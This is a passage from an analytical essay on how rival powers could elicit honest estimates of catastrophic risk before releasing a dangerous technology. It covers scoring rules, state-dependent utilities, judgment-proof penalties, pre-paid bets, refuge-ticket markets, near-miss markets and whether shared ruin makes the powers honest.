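*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) analyzes the general problem of experts who have a stake in the event itself, rather than in a decision that depends on the forecast. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to an expert, even a large stake in the event does not change the best report. The stake distorts the report when the event changes what an extra dollar is worth. Rewarding experts with lottery tickets can correct for risk aversion, but only if they have no stake in the event.

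*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think there is a 10 percent chance that he will stay paralyzed. But if money would be worth three times as much to her with a healthy husband to share it, the same indifference implies a 25 percent chance. No record of her bets, however long, can show which is right, because a different assumption about how much she values money in each case can offset any change in her assumed beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage admitted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

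*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) tested a mild version of the problem with 301 people in Burkina Faso, most of them students. Participants forecast the results of dice rolls under a Brier-type rule that paid up to about $9. Some would also receive a bonus of roughly $4 or $18 if the event occurred. Because the bonus makes extra money less valuable to a cautious person when the event occurs, that person should report a lower probability. Participants did, and the larger bonus had a larger effect, although the shift was smaller than the theory predicted. The bonuses made no obvious difference for the least likely events, with probabilities of a few percent, so the experiment supports the theory in general but not for the small probabilities that matter most here.

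A forecaster who can also bet on the event elsewhere may reveal even less. In Armantier and Treich's model, someone offered a side bet at three to one reports exactly 25 percent across a range of beliefs and adjusts the bet instead. They also found that forecasts with only hypothetical rewards were noisier but less biased, and suggest that researchers might sometimes prefer them. Hypothetical rewards would not help with B, because it would have a stake in the decision and no financial reason to be honest.

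Liu and Saona correct for a known degree of risk aversion. If the powers knew k, they could make a similar correction by dividing every payment after a catastrophe by k. If k were 0.01, those payments would be a hundred times as large, and if k were zero, no payment would be large enough. The powers would also have to trust one another's claims about k. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that methods based on how people trade money between outcomes cannot recover unbiased beliefs if the experimenter cannot observe the stakes.

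Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using hypothetical choices. In Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's 1990 approach, for example, people compare lotteries that pay out in different circumstances. Tsakas instead proposes using real choices about a related question, or proxy. In one version, from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), the wife hears an encouraging diagnosis but knows there is an even chance that the doctor is a charlatan.

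The powers could do something similar with a warning from a laboratory whose results have an even chance of being pure noise. Suppose B would put the risk at 4 percent if it learned that the warning was noise, and at 12 percent if it learned that it was reliable. The powers ask B how likely it is that the warning was noise, first supposing that a catastrophe happens and then supposing that it doesn't. B's honest answers are 25 percent and 52.2 percent. Since the overall chance of noise is 50 percent, the overall risk m must satisfy

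0.25m + 0.522(1 − m) = 0.5,

which makes m about 8 percent. The risk if the warning was noise is then 0.25 × 8%/0.5, or 4 percent, which is what B believed before it heard the warning.

The powers pay for the first answer only after a catastrophe and for the second only if there isn't one. B never has to weigh money in one case against money in the other, so its answers do not depend on k as long as k is above zero. But if k is zero, B has no reason to answer the first question honestly, and the second answer is not enough by itself to identify B's risk estimate. A power that puts the risk at 1 percent and would raise its estimate to about 9 percent after a reliable warning would give a second answer of 52.2 percent, and so would one that puts the risk at 10 percent and would raise its estimate to 17.5 percent.

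### Penalties that nobody can collect

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay what it owes. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) describes existential risk as an extreme case of this, because few if any of those responsible could be held to account afterwards. Governments would be judgment-proof in the same way.

Suppose A owns assets worth $50 trillion and a catastrophe would destroy nine-tenths of them. The others could then collect at most $5 trillion from A, even if their courts and armies survived. If A believes the risk is 5 percent, its expected penalty is at most $250 billion, which is too small to deter a lie worth $1 trillion.

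Penalties for raising an alarm can still be collected. If k is zero and the release goes ahead, a power pays β(1 − p)q² on average under the Brier score, so it loses money by reporting any risk above zero. If B believes the risk is 4 percent, it would expect to lose 0.0116β by reporting 11 percent and 0.0015β by honestly reporting 4. A would lose nothing by reporting zero, whatever it believed.

Trout proposes charging AI developers before they take the risk. The government would set a fee for each large training run based on a survey of experts, using the Bayesian truth serum to reward honest answers. Most respondents would be independent experts. Developers would also take part, but the government could leave out a company's own estimate when setting that company's fee. Developers could report how dangerous their systems are without revealing the sensitive details behind their estimates.

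A fee like this doesn't depend on anyone surviving a catastrophe. But if the powers used it among themselves, A's rivals would set the fee A pays. Suppose a release is worth $1 trillion to A and a catastrophe would cost the others $19 trillion. If B and C honestly report the chance of catastrophe as 4 and 3 percent, their average of 3.5 percent gives a fee of $665 billion, and A goes ahead. If B reports 11 percent instead, the fee rises to $1.33 trillion, and A gives up the release. Trout's scheme also needs a government that can make participation compulsory, and the three powers don't have one.

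### Paying the pessimist in advance

Two powers can bet on extinction if the optimist pays first. Suppose A gives B $100 billion now, and B promises to repay a larger sum in a year if there has been no catastrophe. A thinks the chance of getting through the year without one is 98 percent, and B thinks it is 96 percent. Ignoring ordinary interest, A gains on average if the repayment is above $102.0 billion, and B gains if it is below $104.2 billion. They can agree on any figure in between.

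An outside fund could turn such loans into a scoring rule. A power that reports a risk of q would receive β(2q − q²) now and repay 2βq if there is no catastrophe. Its expected gain is

β(2q − q²) − (1 − p)2βq = β(2pq − q²),

which is highest when q equals p. A false report costs β(q − p)², just as it does under the Brier score, but nobody has to pay or collect anything after a catastrophe.

This works only if the power can benefit from the money before a catastrophe. Suppose it gets a fraction f of the money's value before any catastrophe, and the rest only if it survives. Its best report is then fp/(fp + 1 − p), which is the earlier formula with f in place of k. A government that puts the money into power stations and research may get very little from it within a year. If it believes the risk is 10 percent and gets a tenth of the value before any catastrophe, it will again report 1.1 percent.

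A power could spend the money at once, but it might then be unable to repay. If it has to leave a deposit as security, it can't spend the deposit. Even a small doubt about repayment can prevent a deal. If A thinks B has a 3 percent chance of defaulting if the world survives, A needs a repayment of at least $105.2 billion, which is more than B will agree to pay.

Ordinary borrowing and saving are also ambiguous evidence of what people expect. Someone who thinks the world will end soon has less reason to save, but so does someone who thinks technology is about to make everyone rich. Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that most people who don't save for retirement are simply improvident. A government that borrows heavily may likewise fear a catastrophe, expect a boom, or want to win an election.

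### Tickets to a shelter

Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, has suggested trading something that stays valuable until just before a disaster. His blog post *Refuge Markets* describes a permanently staffed shelter, perhaps in a mine, with years of food and power. Traders would buy and sell tickets, each good for a place in the shelter on a particular future date. Ticket prices should rise when people think a disaster is more likely.

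The price of a refuge ticket would also change with interest rates and general wealth. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that is about as basic but offers little protection. The key figure is the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket. Traders could also buy tickets that are valid only if a government adopts some policy, and compare that figure with and without the policy. Hanson estimates that a $2 million refuge could support 36 people for four years, or less than $14,000 per person per year.

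Suppose a month at the resort costs $1,000 and buyers value their lives at $5 million. Buyers think the chance of a catastrophe that month is 0.1 percent if the powers allow the release and 0.02 percent if the powers forbid it.

| Condition on the ticket | Monthly risk | Extra chance of surviving a catastrophe in the refuge | Refuge price | Resort tickets per refuge ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
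| Release allowed | 0.1% | 50 points | $3,500 | 3.5 |
| Release forbidden | 0.02% | 50 points | $1,500 | 1.5 |
| Release allowed | 0.1% | 10 points | $1,500 | 1.5 |

The last row shows how the price can mislead. If buyers think a shelter gives little protection against this technology, the price makes the release look no more dangerous than a ban. If the shelter gives no protection at all, the price reveals nothing about the risk. Fox adds that holders must have time to reach the shelter, and that people must still honor their tickets when they arrive.

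A reader of Hanson's first post objected that in a crisis between the United States and Russia, those in power would confiscate the tickets. In the later post, Hanson argues that prices remain useful as long as there is a substantial chance that administrators will honor the tickets. Comparisons between policies would go wrong only if traders expected that chance to depend on the policy. With rival powers, the chance might well depend on the policy, because a release that made war more likely could also make a government more likely to seize the shelters on its territory. Most ticket buyers also would not know what A's secret tests had found.

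Hanson also designed an insurance game played with lottery tickets. Before anyone sees private evidence, the players insure themselves against the events they will later forecast. In equilibrium, they then act as if a ticket were worth the same whatever happened and as if they had all started from the same known prior. Proper scores paid in tickets can then reveal how far their new evidence should move that prior. But A has already run its tests, so it is too late for the three powers to play. The insurance also can't give tickets any value in outcomes where the players die.

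### Learning from near misses

In the blog post *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Armstrong notes that people who greatly overestimate an existential risk gradually lose their bets, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the catastrophe happens. If the risk is 1 percent a year, there is about a 60 percent chance that fifty years will pass without a catastrophe. In that case, a forecaster who always said zero would have a better score throughout than one who correctly said 1 percent.

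Armstrong suggests markets in near misses instead, such as meteors that pass between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and nuclear or biotechnology accidents. These events happen repeatedly and people survive them, so forecasters who underestimate them lose money too. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil similarly proposes that courts impose extra damages for smaller harms correlated with an uninsurable risk. Trout objects that such harms may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the correlation poorly, and that companies might invest in better lawyers instead of safety.

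As with indicator events, the powers would also have to agree on how often a small accident becomes a large one. Past disasters may provide some guidance. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, where the chance that a disaster kills at least s people is proportional to s^(−α). If this pattern holds, most of the expected harm from some kinds of disaster, including wars and earthquakes, comes from events that kill most people on Earth.

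Small changes in α make a large difference over such a range. Of disasters that kill at least a thousand people, about one in 580 would kill eight billion if α is 0.4, but only about one in 14,000 if it is 0.6. A could defend the higher figure and B the lower one, and the record of small accidents might be too short to show which is right. Hanson also warns that a large disruption can cause a social collapse, in which productivity falls out of proportion to the original damage. Small accidents may not show how large a disruption would have to be to cause one.

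### Whether shared ruin makes the powers honest

The danger that makes payments worthless may also make them less necessary. If a false report could kill everyone, including the liar, each power has a reason to want the right decision. A power that knew of a serious flaw might then tell the others without any reward.

How far this goes depends on the risk each power is willing to accept. Like the collective bar, each power's own limit depends on its benefit b from a safe release and its loss L from a catastrophe:

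b/(b + L).

Suppose the loss is 1,000 for both A and C, but a safe release is worth 50 to A and 5 to C. A will then tolerate a risk of up to 4.8 percent, and C up to 0.5 percent. If the risk is above 4.8 percent, both want a ban, and A has no reason to hide the danger. If the risk is between the two limits, A wants a release that C would reject, so A has a reason to understate the risk.

Making the catastrophe worse lowers both limits but leaves them about ten times apart. With a loss of 100,000, they fall to 0.05 and 0.005 percent. Whether this makes the powers less likely to disagree depends on what they know about the risk. If the risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 8 percent, the larger loss cuts the chance that it falls between their limits, where they disagree, from 53 percent to about 0.6 percent. But the powers may not know whether the risk is nearer to 0.001 percent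 or 10 percent. If each tenfold step in that range is equally likely, the chance that they disagree stays at about a quarter.

A's reassurances are also hard to believe. Suppose only A knows the risk, C decides, and C considers every figure from 0 to 8 percent equally likely. If A calls the technology safe whenever it wants a release, C will put the risk at about 2.4 percent, nearly five times the most it will accept. With the larger loss, C's estimate after A's reassurance falls to 0.025 percent, still five times its new limit. In this example, C can act on A's reassurance only if A's limit is no more than about twice C's.

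C can believe a warning from A, however, because A would oppose a release only if the risk were far above what C would accept. Such a warning could matter a great deal if C was about to allow the release. If B tolerates a risk of only 0.5 percent and C tolerates 4.8 percent, C can trust B when it says the technology is safe. But B is so eager for a ban that its warning would not change C's decision, as in the earlier cheap-talk example.

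The powers may not agree on how bad extinction would be. If two governments each expect a benefit of 50, one that counts only its living citizens might put the loss at 1,000, while one that also counts future generations might put it at 100,000. The first would accept a risk of up to 4.8 percent and the second only 0.05 percent, though the same event would destroy both.

Fear of a catastrophe also restrains A less if A doubts that a ban would hold. Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a rival would break the ban and release an equally dangerous technology, from which A would gain nothing. A ban then removes only a fifth of the danger. A would rather release its own technology as long as the risk is below 50/250, or 20 percent, so it has a reason to hide any risk up to that level.
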